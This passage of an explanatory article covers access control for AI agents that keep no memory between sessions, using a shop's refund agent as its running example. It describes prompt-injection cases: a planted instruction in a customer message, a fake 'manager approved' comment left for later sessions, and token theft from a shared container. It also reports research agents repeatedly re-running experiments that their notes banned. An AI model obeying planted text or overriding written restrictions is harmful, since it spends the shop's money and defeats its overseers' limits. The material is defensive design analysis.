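# System-enforced access control for AI agents that retain no memory between interactions

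## What is an AI agent without memory, and what is access control?

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a database search or a mail program, and that chooses its own steps towards a goal. Many agents start each run with no memory of earlier runs. Access control is the branch of computer security that deals with who may do what to which resource. It matters for these agents because an agent that was refused yesterday doesn't remember the refusal and can make the same request today. A restriction that has to last from one day to the next must therefore be stored somewhere other than the model's memory.

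Suppose a shop runs an agent that handles refunds. The shop lets it read orders, refund up to $100 per order and $1,000 per day, and send mail only to the customer on the order. Each customer request opens a new session, which is one run of the agent from start to finish, and at busy times several sessions run at once. The daily limit applies to all sessions combined.

### One session from start to finish

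A language model's output depends on its weights and its context. The weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same while people use the model. The context is the text the model receives at that step. The weights contain general patterns, such as how a complaint about broken crockery usually reads, but nothing about the dinner set in order 4417, which left the warehouse last Tuesday. Any information specific to the case has to be in the context.

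The harness is ordinary software that assembles the model's input, carries out the actions the model requests and returns the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, and the refund agent would follow the same one.

The harness first builds a list containing general instructions, definitions of the available tools, a description of the surroundings, and finally the customer's message. In Codex, each message also has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest to lowest priority) that indicates how much weight its content should have. The harness sends the list to the model, which returns either a message for the user or a tool call, a structured request that the harness run a named operation with given arguments. For the dinner set, the model would probably return a call to read order 4417. The model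 only produces text, so the harness reads the order, appends the call and its result to the list, and sends everything to the model again.

The context now contains the price, $140, and the model calls the refund tool for that amount. The tool returns a refusal because the amount is over the limit for one order. The refusal also goes into the context, so the model can request $100 instead. That refund goes through, the customer gets an email, and the model then produces a closing message with no tool call, which ends the cycle. If the customer replies in the same conversation, the harness sends the whole accumulated list again with the reply at the end. The list can't grow forever because every model has a maximum context length. Near that maximum, Codex applies compaction, which replaces the older material with a shorter substitute.

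The next morning the same customer writes again and a new session opens. The harness assembles the same instructions and tool definitions, followed by the new message. This input doesn't include order 4417, the refused $140 or the granted $100. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as saying of long-running agents that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". The model may request the $140 again, or another $100, and given only this input, either request is as reasonable as it was the day before.

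The effects of the first session persist. The customer has the money and the mail, and the shop's order database has a record of the refund. But the model lost access to these facts when the session ended, and it can recover them only through a tool call or supplied text.

### Three things called "stateless"

Engineers call a system stateless when it keeps nothing from one request to the next. They apply the term to a single model call, an agent across its sessions, or a whole service, and a system can be stateless at one of these levels while keeping state at another.

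A stateless model call is the most basic case. Anthropic's documentation page *Using the Messages API* describes the company's API as stateless, which means that the caller sends the full conversation every time. OpenAI describes each of its text generation requests as "independent and stateless". So even within one session, the model starts from nothing at every step, and the harness provides the continuity. Bolin concedes that resending the conversation makes the total data Codex sends grow with the square of the conversation's length. OpenAI's API has an option that would avoid the resending, but Codex does not use it, mainly to keep requests stateless and to suit customers who do not want OpenAI to retain their data.

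Anthropic points out that the earlier replies in the list need not come from the model, because the caller may write "synthetic" ones. The model's only record of its past conduct is the text the caller sends.

A stateless agent is one whose model carries nothing from one session to the next. The refund agent is stateless, although its context grows with each step within a session. Another agent might make the same stateless calls and still carry information between sessions if its harness keeps a memory store (a file or database of notes from earlier sessions) and copies some of those notes into later contexts.

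Whether a service is stateless depends on how engineers run its servers. The Model Context Protocol (2026), or MCP, a common standard by which agents discover and call tools, became stateless with its version of 28 July 2026. Under the previous version, a client first opened a protocol session, and its later requests had to carry an identifier that tied them to one copy of the server. The new version removes both steps, so any copy can answer any request. The applications behind the servers can still keep state. The MCP maintainers give the example of a tool that creates a shopping basket and returns a basket number, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument whenever it adds an item. The number is held in the model's context, so the model loses it when the agent's session ends, but the application may still hold the basket.

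Harnesses can also be stateless. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that keeps a log of every event outside the harness. Anthropic calls this log the "session", a word most people would use for the run itself. Nothing in the harness has to survive a crash, because a new harness can read the log and resume from the last event.

The refund agent makes stateless calls and is a stateless agent, but the shop's system around it keeps state. That system needs a running total to enforce a limit of $1,000 a day.

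### Products that remember

Many assistants appear to remember, and their makers now offer several features that support this, all of which work by supplying stored text again. With the OpenAI option that Codex does not use, a developer refers to an earlier response by its identifier and OpenAI's servers fetch the history. This saves the developer some typing and network traffic, but the model still processes the whole history. *Responses API*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes documentation stating that OpenAI bills all the earlier input in the chain as input again.

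Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) announce a test version, dated 2 November, of a similar feature called message threads. Anthropic's servers keep the conversation, and the developer sends only the new messages. A thread expires five minutes after its last request, and Anthropic deletes it within an hour of its last use, so it can connect the steps of one session but is unlikely to last until the next day.

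Prompt caching can resemble memory, but it adds nothing to an agent's context. The provider keeps computation from an earlier call and reuses it to reduce the computation needed for a later one. Bolin explains that this works only where the new prompt begins with exactly the same text as the old one, so the new prompt must still include that text.

Notes can carry information over longer spans. Anthropic offers a memory tool that lets the model write text to files that later sessions can read. A refusal from yesterday reaches today's model only if something recorded it and then put the record into the model's context.

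### The vocabulary of access control

The basic ideas of access control are half a century old. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) begins with the example of an airline. A human reservation agent may make bookings, and may cancel them for passengers whose names he can supply. A boarding agent may also print the passenger list for his own flights. The airline might withhold the list from the reservation agent so that the right level of management reviews any police request for it. Both employees use the same computer, which must enforce the difference in their authority.

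A principal is the person, agent or service in whose name a request is made. Saltzer and Schroeder call it "the unit of accountability". A resource is anything that needs protection, such as an order record, the shop's payment account or its outgoing mail. A permission allows one particular form of access, so permission to read an order is separate from permission to change it. The policy is the set of machine-readable rules that assign permissions to principals for given resources and under given conditions.

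Work on agents has added a few terms to this list. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey, uses "grant" for the part of a user's authority that the user hands to an agent for a task, under stated conditions. It also distinguishes the tools an agent can invoke from the actions it is authorized to take. For example, the refund agent's mail tool may well accept any address, but the shop permits only one address per order.

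Authentication, which establishes who is making a request, is easily confused with authorization, which determines what that principal may do. If the refund agent presents a valid credential (a secret or signed token that proves authority), the payment service has good reason to believe that the request comes from that agent, but it must still check whether the agent is allowed to issue a $400 refund. Authorization for one action also doesn't extend to others. Zhou and Zhang observe that access to a document need not include authority to transmit it. Likewise, the refund agent may be allowed to read a customer's order but not to mail it to someone else.

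Saltzer and Schroeder describe protection as a wall around each object, with a guard at the door who compares something he knows with something the visitor has. Saltzer and Schroeder also list eight design principles, two of which recur in almost all current writing about agents.

Least privilege is the principle that every program and every user should hold only the privileges that the job requires. Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. The refund agent does not need a function that exports the whole customer list, so the shop should not give it one, however well the agent behaves. Agents make the principle harder to apply than it was in 1975 because they can choose among plans that need different resources, as Zhou and Zhang note. The shop has to set the minimum privileges before it knows which plan the agent will choose.

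Complete mediation is the rule that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". Saltzer and Schroeder conclude from this that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. They also conclude that designers should be suspicious of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed. If the shop lowers its refund limit to $50 at noon, a session that opened at 11:55 must not use an approval from before the change to keep refunding $100.

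Both men called their principles warnings and said that a design that violates one deserves careful review.

### The reference monitor

Three years earlier, the US Air Force had commissioned a study of a similar problem. It wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it had to assume that some user with legitimate access was hostile and could write and run their own programs. Defences that only keep outsiders out would not stop such a user. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) presents the study panel's solution, a mechanism called the reference monitor, which checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of what that user or program may do. One can draw the list as a matrix, with a row for each principal, a column for each resource and the permitted operations in the cells.

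Such a mechanism must meet three requirements. It must be tamper-proof, and the system must always invoke it. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise they cannot know that it meets the other two requirements.

Anderson tested a contemporary commercial system, the Honeywell 635 computer running the GCOS III operating system, against the requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a kind of reference monitoring. But programs called on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the confinement switched off, so the check did not always take place. Even if the operating system is counted as the monitor, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify. The system was also vulnerable to tampering, since several test teams had already broken in.

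The same questions apply to an agent. The enforcement point is the place outside the model where software compares a request with the policy and allows or refuses it. For the refund agent, it could sit directly in front of the payment service. If the agent also has a general web tool that can reach the payment service by another route, it can avoid the check, and the second requirement fails. If the agent can edit the policy file, the first requirement fails. Codex is a real case of partial coverage. Its harness gives the model a written description of the sandbox, the restricted environment in which commands run, but Bolin notes that the sandbox applies only to Codex's own shell tool. Tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

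*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) argues that the model could not be its own monitor. Attackers could methodically search for inputs that get past a hypothetical monitor that correctly denies access 99% of the time. The deeper problem is that a monitor must be verifiable, and nobody can prove that a language model will enforce a policy in every case, whereas a competent programmer can check a few dozen lines of code that compare a sum with a limit.

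Even a working reference monitor has a limited job. Anderson assumed that other measures would identify users, guard the premises and protect the communication lines. The monitor also needs facts to base its decisions on, and for the refund agent these facts differ from rule to rule.

| Rule | What the check needs besides the request itself |
|---|---|
| Read orders | Proof that the request comes from the refund agent |
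| Refund up to $100 an order | The same proof, and all earlier refunds on that order |
| Refund up to $1,000 a day | The same proof, and the day's refunds in every session, finished or still running |
| Mail only the customer on the order | The same proof, and the address in the order record |

The model can include an address or a running total in its request, but those values may be wrong, so the enforcement point has to get them from the shop's own records. The two refund limits form a stateful policy, meaning that each decision depends on earlier actions as well as the present request. A session that starts at 4 p.m. has no refunds in its context, even though the shop's ledger may already show $960 in refunds for the day.

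## How is an agent designed to start afresh each time?

The shop could have given its refund agent a memory store with notes on every customer. Leaving it out is a common design choice. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that do keep such state, observes that developers usually build and test agents as systems that reset after each task. The attraction is that earlier runs don't affect the present one, so a designer checking whether the agent is safe has to examine only the present run's input and tool calls.

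Some teams also reset the context in the middle of a task. Anthropic did this because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish its work too early as it neared its context limit. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer did this, so the resets became unnecessary. The access-control reasons for resetting depend less on one model's behavior, but resetting for those reasons has its own drawbacks.

### What has to live outside the model

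A new session needs facts that the old context held, so the shop must store them elsewhere. It must decide which component holds each kind of state and who may write to that state. One reasonable division looks like this.

| State | Where the shop keeps it | Who may write to it |
|---|---|---|
| Progress of a task | Session log, outside the harness | The harness, which can add events but not change old ones |
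| Customer and order data | Order database | Staff and the shop's order software; the agent only through tools that change a few named fields |
| Policy | Policy store | The staff responsible for refunds |
| Grant for one session | Grant store | The service that opens sessions, within the policy |
| Credentials | Vault | The service that issues them |
| Refunds paid | Payment ledger | The payment service |
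| Audit log | Separate log store | The enforcement point and the payment service, which can only add entries |

The model does not appear in the right-hand column because it only produces text. The harness writes the session log, although most of the log may be text from the model. If an entry contains text from the model stating that a manager approved $140, the entry is evidence only that the model produced that text.

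Anthropic first ran its hosted agents without this separation, keeping the log, the harness and the sandbox in one container (an isolated environment for running programs). If the container failed, the session was lost. To find out why a session had stalled, engineers had to open a command line inside the container, but because it often held customers' data too, Anthropic says it essentially could not debug. The code that Claude wrote also ran next to the credentials. An attacker who had planted an instruction in something Claude read needed only to make Claude read its own environment to steal access tokens, and could then use them to open new sessions without restrictions. Anthropic now keeps many of the credentials in a vault. A proxy fetches them and makes the calls to outside services, so the harness never sees them. OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026) similarly recommends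 separating the harness from the environment where the model's code runs, and advises designers to assume that someone will attempt prompt injection.

Keeping the policy separate also makes it easier to change. InfoQ's *Building a Least-Privilege AI Agent Gateway for Infrastructure Automation* presents a demonstration system, not meant for production, in which agents ask a gateway to change servers and networks. The gateway passes each request to a separate policy program, so staff can change the rules without reinstalling the gateway. The shop could similarly lower its refund limit without changing the agent.

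The data a policy relies on needs the same protection as the policy itself, which is easy to overlook. The enforcement point, for example, takes the customer's mail address from the order record. If one of the agent's tools can edit that address, the agent can write to anyone and every check will still pass.

### A refund session from start to finish

Suppose a customer writes on Thursday about a cracked lamp that cost $60. The shop's systems could handle the request in eight steps.

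1. The website identifies the customer through her login and passes her customer number to the service that opens sessions. A name in the message would prove nothing, since anyone can type a name.
2. That service loads the current policy, records its version number and works out the grant. Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, a proposal from the network company Cloudflare, describes how. Staff approve a template for each type of task in advance. When a task starts, the system keeps only those permissions in the template that both the person behind the task and the agent service hold, and then applies the rules of whoever owns the data. The result is a ceiling, which the agent cannot negotiate upwards. Here it covers reading this customer's orders, refunding up to $100 on each and writing to her address.
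3. The identity service issues a credential that expires with the task. The credential never enters the model's context.
4. The harness opens a clean sandbox if the task needs one. An agent that only calls a refund tool may never need one. Anthropic used to prepare a container for every session regardless, and when it began to start containers on demand, the median wait for the first output fell by roughly 60%. For the slowest 5% of sessions, the wait fell by more than 90%.
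5. The harness assembles the context from the instructions, the tool definitions and the customer's message.
6. The agent runs. It reads the order and requests a refund of $60, and the enforcement point checks each call.
7. The payment service records the refund, the order software updates the order, and the harness writes the last event to the session log.
8. The harness destroys the sandbox, and the credential expires.

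Silverlock would add a check before the credential and the tools become active. The system examines everything that will enter the context, including any notes restored from earlier sessions. If it cannot classify some of that material, the task starts with fewer permissions or does not start.

The last step, deleting the environment, can fail without anyone noticing. InfoQ's demonstration gives each job an environment with a random name and deletes it in a part of the program that runs even when the job fails. Environments can still be left behind, despite InfoQ's claim that this guarantees no leftovers, because the program ignores errors from the delete command and the deletion code would not run at all if the machine lost power. InfoQ lists leaked sandboxes as a risk and suggests an automatic expiry time for them.

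If the policy changes during a session, the system must determine whether the version from the second step still applies. In Silverlock, an approved change applies only to future tasks and a running task keeps its original ceiling, so an agent can't gain authority halfway through. But if the shop lowered its refund limit from $100 to $50, this rule would let a running session keep refunding $100, which is the mistake Saltzer and Schroeder warned about. The shop can avoid both problems if the enforcement point checks each refund against both the original ceiling and the current policy, and applies the lower limit.

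### How an interrupted task resumes

If the harness crashes during the lamp refund, a new harness in Anthropic's service resumes the work from the session log. OpenAI's toolkit saves snapshots of the agent's state and can restore the latest one in a fresh container. In both cases, the harness rebuilds the model's context from storage.

The difficult case is a crash between an action and its record. For example, the log may show a request to refund $60 but no result. The request may never have reached the payment service, or the service may have paid and its reply was lost. The Model Context Protocol specification (2026) requires the client to send the request again under a new request number when the connection carrying a reply breaks. The payment service therefore can't use that number to recognise a repeat, and the customer may receive $120.

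The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a label that stays the same across all attempts at one action, so that the service performs the action only once. InfoQ's gateway accepts such a key but reads it from the agent's arguments, and a model with a rebuilt context might make up a new one. It is safer for the shop's harness to create the key and write it to the session log before sending the request. This stops accidental repeats within one task, but not a repeat caused by a customer who returns the next day and asks again, because her new session will produce a new key.

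Tasks also stop when they have to wait for a person. Under the new version of the Model Context Protocol, a tool that needs confirmation returns its question and a string recording its progress. The client collects the answer and resends the original call with the answer and the string, so any copy of the server can continue the task. In the maintainers' published example, the string holds a step number and three file names, in an encoding that anyone can reverse. If a server kept an approved refund amount in such a string, it would have to sign the string, or a dishonest client could change the amount.

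For state that lasts longer, the protocol now relies on identifiers such as the basket number in the previous section. Alexander (2026) explains in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* why the protocol abandoned sessions. The old specification didn't define when a session began or ended. ChatGPT opened a new one for each tool call, most desktop programs kept one open while they ran, and web clients typically opened one per page. A basket tied to a protocol session could therefore vanish between two calls or appear in every conversation in a window. Few servers depended on sessions, which were optional for servers according to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body. Alexander had a language model classify a random sample of 1,000 open-source servers, and it classified 2.5% as keeping application state under a session identifier and 90% as making no reference to one.

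A basket number appears in the conversation, so any program that saves the conversation also saves the number, and the model can use it when the user returns. But if compaction drops the number, the model can no longer refer to the basket, even though the basket still exists. Other people can also copy the number from a chat, so Alexander advises servers to check it against the requester's identity on every call. The old session identifiers had the same weakness. One official toolkit accepted them without checking that they came from the user who had opened the session.

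### What the shop gains

The first benefit of starting afresh is that it limits how long an attack can last. If a customer's message contains a planted instruction to treat every order as damaged, that instruction disappears with the context when the session ends. An agent that kept notes might save the instruction, and Ding and colleagues point out that a poisoned note can take effect long after the attacker has left. Filtering the current prompt does not remove a note that is already in storage.

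Containment doesn't recover money already paid out during the corrupted session or remove the planted text from the session log. If a harness resumes that session, the model receives the planted instruction again. After a suspected attack, the shop should start a new session from the order records and leave the old log for the investigators.

A fresh start also simplifies policy changes. When the spending limit drops to $50, the next session receives the new policy and has no notes from when the limit was $100. Agents with memory can keep applying the old limit. Ding and colleagues describe summaries that override newer evidence because memory search ranks them higher, and saved credentials that still work long after the user meant them to expire.

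The shop can also compare two versions of the agent's instructions by running the same complaint through each, knowing that no old notes influenced either result. It needs many runs of each version because a model's output varies. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* explains that a developer can reconstruct a whole run from the session log, which helps with these comparisons. Silverlock uses them to trim permissions. A permission that many successful runs never used is a candidate for removal, although it may be needed in a rare emergency.

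### What it pays

The agent must be given its context again in every session, which takes time and money. Under the old version of MCP, for example, a server could offer different tools in different protocol sessions, so every helper agent had to fetch every server's tool list for itself. Fifty helpers using ten servers made 500 fetches. Alexander calculates that ten fetches are now enough, one per server, because the helpers can share a copy of each list.

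The agent also repeats work. A customer who described the crack on Monday may have to describe it again on Wednesday, and the agent has to reread the order and may again request the $140 that was already refused. Ding and colleagues list reduced repetition among the main benefits of keeping state, along with adapting to each user and improving without retraining.

The main security drawback of starting afresh is that the agent does not become more cautious with experience. A human clerk who has heard the same story about a broken lamp from nine new accounts will be suspicious of the tenth, but the refund agent treats the tenth as it treated the first. To catch the pattern, the shop needs other software to compare the records of many sessions.

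But experience can also make an agent less careful. Ding and colleagues cite work by Xu and colleagues, who showed that routine interactions can gradually make an agent with memory less likely to ask for confirmation and expand what it will do without asking. For example, a preference for fast checkout, built up over many conversations, can lead the agent to buy something without asking for confirmation. The refund agent cannot drift in this way because it retains no memory between interactions.

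Memory does not reliably make agents better at their work either. The survey reports that one system used its knowledge of a user to resolve vague requests that a stateless agent could not. It also reports that some agents designed to learn from experience performed worse over long periods than the same kind of agent without memory.

### Agents that keep their state

Ding and colleagues call an agent "always-on" if its behaviour depends on state from before the current task. An agent that runs once a day and reads its notes qualifies, while one that runs continuously but clears everything between requests does not. The agent must also have a lasting identity, have its own state, which it can change, and use that state in later actions.

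According to the survey, each piece of stored state raises questions about who authorized it to influence an action, which users and tasks it may serve, and whether anyone can revise it. Other questions are where it came from, whether the system can undo decisions based on it, and whether it is only evidence or something the agent will execute. An agent that resets avoids these questions by forgetting everything, which makes it, in the survey's words, "safe in a narrow sense" but useless for work that must build on earlier work.

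Of the 435 works in the survey, 160 deal with revising stored state, but only 72 deal with the authority behind it, and 27 offer a way to roll back. Ding and colleagues accept that this imbalance is sensible for the disposable state that makes up much of what agents store, such as a preference that can be overwritten if it is wrong. They are concerned with state that is both lasting and consequential, such as permissions, credentials and lists of unfinished tasks.

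The shop has state of that sort, even though its agent has none. It still has to check whether a grant is current and work out how to reverse a wrong refund. Because the state is in ordinary databases with separate owners, the shop can do both with ordinary access rules and corrections to the ledger, without searching through the model's notes or a later session's summaries of them.

### Memory by accident

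This advantage disappears if the agent can write anywhere that later sessions read. Suppose the agent can fill in a free-text comment field in the order database. On Monday, someone tricks the agent into writing "manager approved full refund" in the comments on order 4417. On Tuesday, a new session reads the order, and the comment enters its context as if it were a fact. The comment field now works as a memory store, without the checks that a designer would have built into one.

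Any shared, writable place can serve this purpose, including files in a common folder, support tickets and package registries (the servers from which programs download software components). Such places can also connect sessions that run at the same time.

To find these places, the shop has to list, for every tool, what each session can write and which later sessions can read it. Destroying the sandbox does not remove the comment, because it is stored in the order database. Removing every shared place is rarely possible, since a refund agent has to change something outside its own session to issue a refund.

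The shop can narrow what passes through. It can replace the comment field with a short list of reason codes, such as "damaged" or "late", so that a session can record why it paid but cannot leave instructions. After an agent has read sensitive data, Silverlock's model closes the agent's routes to the outside but allows for narrow outputs like these. Silverlock adds that such restrictions do not prove every permitted output safe. A reason code can still mislead the next session if the first session chose the wrong one.

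## Can a model learn a restriction that it will not remember?

A refusal on Monday can change what the refund agent does for the rest of that session. The refusal can also affect Tuesday's session if someone retrains the model, which changes the weights that every session uses, or if the harness saves a note and copies it into the new context.

### Correcting a model in conversation

In *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026) tested how long a correction lasts in ordinary chat. They sent 1,600 prompts to each of six commercial systems. Every prompt asked for a short first-person text justifying some form of digital abuse, such as tracking a partner. Four systems refused fewer than 1% of the prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all but 54, and ChatGPT 5.2 refused all but 142.

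After each of those 196 failures, the researchers sent a follow-up message in the same conversation that identified the text as harmful and cited the EU directive on violence against women. In every eligible case, the next reply acknowledged the harm and accepted the criticism. The researchers then put the same prompts to fresh sessions that contained none of the earlier conversation. Claude again produced the harmful text for 52 of its 54 prompts (96.3%), and ChatGPT for 137 of its 142 (96.5%). Seven days later, the figures were 54 of 54 and 140 of 142 (98.6%). The preprint dates the first repeat to the same day in one place and to one day later in another. This discrepancy hardly matters, because the fresh sessions contained no correction that could fade with time, and the increase over the week is only two or three prompts per system, which could easily be chance.

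Lyu and colleagues explain that commercial services do not update a model's weights or safety policy in response to criticism in a chat, so the repair exists only in the context. The result is therefore unsurprising, but the numbers are still useful because a model that apologises and corrects its mistake looks much like one that has learned a lasting lesson.

The study tested chat, not tool use. The correction was a user's complaint about existing text rather than software refusing an action. An agent that receives an error from a payment service gets a clearer signal and might respond differently within the session, but the error message disappears with the context, just as the complaint did.

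Another result of the study favours prompts. When the researchers put a short preamble before the request, saying that the directive applied and that they would treat support for abuse as harmful, all six systems refused nearly everything, including the four that had almost never refused. So the models could apply the rule when it was in the context before the request.

### A learner that counts

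Even an agent that remembered every refusal might need many of them. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) analyses an idealised agent that repeatedly faces a situation in which completing its task would break a rule of conduct. The agent either completes the task or follows the rule, then observes which choice people reward. For each situation, it counts its past encounters (*n*) and those in which people rewarded completing the task (*k*). It starts as if it had already seen α cases in which breaking the rule was right and β in which it was wrong, where α and β are positive. It completes the task with probability (α + *k*) / (α + β + *n*).

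If the rule has no exceptions, people never reward breaking it and *k* stays at zero. The chance of a violation at the next encounter is then

α / (α + β + *n*).

If α = β = 1, the agent starts with no leaning either way. Its chance of a violation is 1/2 at the first encounter (*n* = 0) and 1/100 after 98 encounters. This chance never reaches zero, because the numerator stays at 1 as *n* grows. The expected number of violations is about 4.2 over the first 99 encounters and keeps growing, though more and more slowly.

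Brennan and colleagues let this agent keep its counts. A stateless agent loses them, so *n* resets to zero at the start of each session. The table assumes one encounter with the rule per session.

| Past encounters | Chance of violation, counts kept | Chance of violation, counts lost after each session |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 8 | 1/10 | 1/2 |
| 98 | 1/100 | 1/2 |
| 998 | 1/1,000 | 1/2 |

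Over 99 encounters, the forgetful agent can expect 49.5 violations, compared with 4.2 for an agent that remembers. If each session contains three encounters, the chance of a violation falls from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4 within a session, so someone who watched only one session would see the agent learn. The chance returns to 1/2 when the next session starts, which gives about 36 violations over the same 99 encounters.

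Forgetting matters much less if the model starts out with the rule. With α = 1 and β = 10,000, the chance of a violation is about 1 in 10,000 from the beginning. Over 139 encounters, the expected number of violations is about 0.014, whether or not the agent keeps its counts. A stateless agent may therefore be quite reliable about rules that its training has instilled, such as not helping with an obvious fraud. Forgetting remains a problem for rules that its training could not have contained, such as this shop's limit of $100 per order.

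This learner recognises every situation correctly, gets a clear signal after each action and counts without error. A language model does none of this reliably, and its chance of breaking a rule can depend on how a customer words the request. Brennan and colleagues also trained small neural networks in the same setting. A network that kept retraining on its whole history came close to the judgments people had rewarded, while one that trained only on the newest observation did not improve with experience. They accept that these experiments do not establish how deployed language models behave. The formula shows how one simple kind of learning depends on retained experience, but it does not give the refund agent's actual error rate.

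### Fixed prohibitions

A designer could avoid the learning period by building the rule into the agent. In the model of Brennan and colleagues, this corresponds to an infinite β, which means the agent never takes the forbidden action, whatever it experiences.

A prohibition is easiest to justify when a single violation can end the deployment, for instance because a regulator halts it. Even a tiny chance of violation per copy adds up across many copies. With β = 10,000, a deployment of 100 copies has only a 25% chance of getting through 139 encounters without a violation. A prohibition guarantees that no violation occurs, as long as the rule is correct, and later experience cannot weaken it.

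The case against never taking a forbidden action is that the agent can't find out that the rule was wrong. In the model, people's rewards determine which copies of the agent survive into the next generation. If people want the forbidden action in 5% of cases, a population that never takes it dies out the first time such a case comes up, after 20 encounters on average. A learner with a weak prior would have learned the exception.

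That outcome is harsher than most real ones, because the basic model removes every copy that took the unrewarded action. Brennan and colleagues also examine a version in which copies that refuse can survive in smaller numbers. In that version, always refusing can be the best policy even if people occasionally want the action. The researchers recommend a prohibition or a very strong prior where the right conduct is well established and violations do serious harm, and they recommend learning where people's judgments are uncertain or likely to change.

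The shop's limit of $1,000 a day is a good candidate for a prohibition. Deciding whether a photograph shows a cracked lamp or a scratched one is better left open. But the shop can also put the prohibition at the enforcement point instead of inside the agent, an option this analysis leaves out. Staff can then raise the limit if it is too low, but to find that out they need a record of what the system refused.

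### Putting the rule into the weights

A change to the weights lasts from one session to the next, but making one requires access to the weights or to a service that trains them. A shop that uses a commercial model through an ordinary API has neither, but one that runs an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, can do its own training.

That training now takes little compute. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Self-Direction, in which an agent learns from its own failures. After a failed task, the model reviews the record of what it did and writes up to 24 short examples of better procedure. The software uses these to train an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that it adds to the model's weights without changing the originals. For a model with 27 billion parameters, an adapter takes up about 85 megabytes.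 Training one takes about a minute and a half on an H200, a data-centre graphics processor, plus the time to review the record and write the examples.

The software stores the adapters in a library. When a new task arrives, a router compares the task's description with those of earlier failed tasks and loads the adapter for the most similar one. If the attempt with the adapter fails, the software removes the adapter and retries the task once with the original model.

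On GAIA, a set of 165 research questions with checkable answers, this raised success from 38.8% to 55.8%. Part of the gain comes from trying again, since the unmodified agent gained 10.9 points when it had three attempts at each question and any success counted. But putting the lessons into adapters also scored 10.3 points higher than putting them in the context. On Claw-Eval, a test of work with mock email, calendars and business software, the share of tasks that the agent completed in all three runs rose from 51.6% to 64.6%. These results are fairly good evidence that an agent can carry a lesson into later sessions through its weights.

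It is weaker evidence about restrictions, because the lessons concern how to complete a task and the tests reward completing it. Kansal and colleagues did not train an agent not to do something and then have a customer argue with it. The adapters also depend on a router outside the model. A lesson has an effect only if the router selects its adapter, and a mismatched adapter made the agent perform worse than it did with none. If a customer describes an over-limit refund in unfamiliar words, the router may well load the wrong adapter. Putting all the lessons into one adapter would remove the need to choose, but that worked less well than keeping them separate.

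Conventional fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, is slower. Kansal and colleagues note that it typically needs a separate training process and substantial data, and that it can damage abilities the model already had. Later training can also undo a rule. In the counting model above, if an agent starting from α = β = 1 follows a rule through 100 encounters and then moves to training that rewards only finished tasks, it will probably break the rule at least once in the next 12 encounters, although it will not come to favour breaking it until the 100th. Brennan and colleagues also consider an agent that gives recent experience more weight, moving its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new observation. This agent comes to favour breaking the rule within seven encounters, however long it followed the rule before. Its short memory also lets it adapt sooner when people change their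 minds.

These costs help explain why developers seldom train one customer's rule into the weights of a commercial model. Many businesses use the same weights, and a $100 order limit that suits a crockery shop would be useless to a furniture shop. The rules also change more often than anyone would want to retrain the model. Even after training, the shop would have to test whether the model followed the rule, since nobody can read a spending limit from a model's weights.

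### Writing the rule down

A note is much easier to change. Anyone with access to the file can write "never refund more than $100 per order", and the next session can start with that line in its context. This works only if someone writes the note, the store keeps it, the harness retrieves it at the right moment and the model acts on it.

The last of these failed at Amazon. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes research agents that worked for twelve weeks on software that helps to recommend books. The agents repeatedly changed the software or its settings, ran the training and measured the result. One of the two systems had a file of instructions and findings that people maintained, which included the line "100 epochs causes overfitting—do not re-test", meaning that 100 passes through the training data made the results worse. The agent still tested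 100 epochs at least six times, across several runs. According to Chandran and colleagues, agents that repeated a failed experiment tended to justify it by saying that circumstances had changed.

In the other system, an agent put the same prohibited file operation back into its code six times in four iterations, before any training run had finished. Chandran and colleagues do not state whether the agent's notes included that ban, so the agent may have lacked this information. That explanation is less likely in the 100-epoch case, because the written instruction was explicit. Even so, six repeats in a system that ran more than 150 experiments do not show that the note was worthless. Judging its value would require knowing how often the agent would have tried 100 epochs without it.

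Whether agents write useful notes is a separate problem. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) gave agents a stream of 200 different grid puzzles, eight for each of 25 hidden rules. The agents paid for worked examples and for wrong answers, so an agent that remembered a rule could save money when the rule returned. The researchers then gave each agent new puzzles based on the same rules and compared its costs with those of an identical agent whose notes they erased before every puzzle.

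An agent running on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, saved nothing measurable by keeping its notes. One running on the stronger GLM-5.3 Flash saved 12%, but the margin of error included zero. The GLM agent saved 74% when the researchers gave it expert guidance, including the instruction to store one tested program for each rule and reuse it. The same guidance did almost nothing for the smaller model. Notes can therefore work very well if the model is capable enough and someone has told it what to record.

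A simple program did better than either agent's unguided notes. It stored each rule's worked examples and replayed them whenever the rule came back, which saved 37% with the small model and 44% with the larger one, compared with the same model without storage. The program didn't depend on the model deciding to save anything. This suggests letting the shop's harness record each refusal automatically, whatever the agent chooses to write.

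Training the small model to imitate the larger one's moves saved 57% on rules it had seen and 29% on rules it hadn't, while notes gave little or no benefit. This supports Kansal and colleagues on the value of weights, though here the lessons came from a stronger model. Lenton and colleagues also tried training the small model on its own attempts, without success.

### Notes that go beyond the instruction

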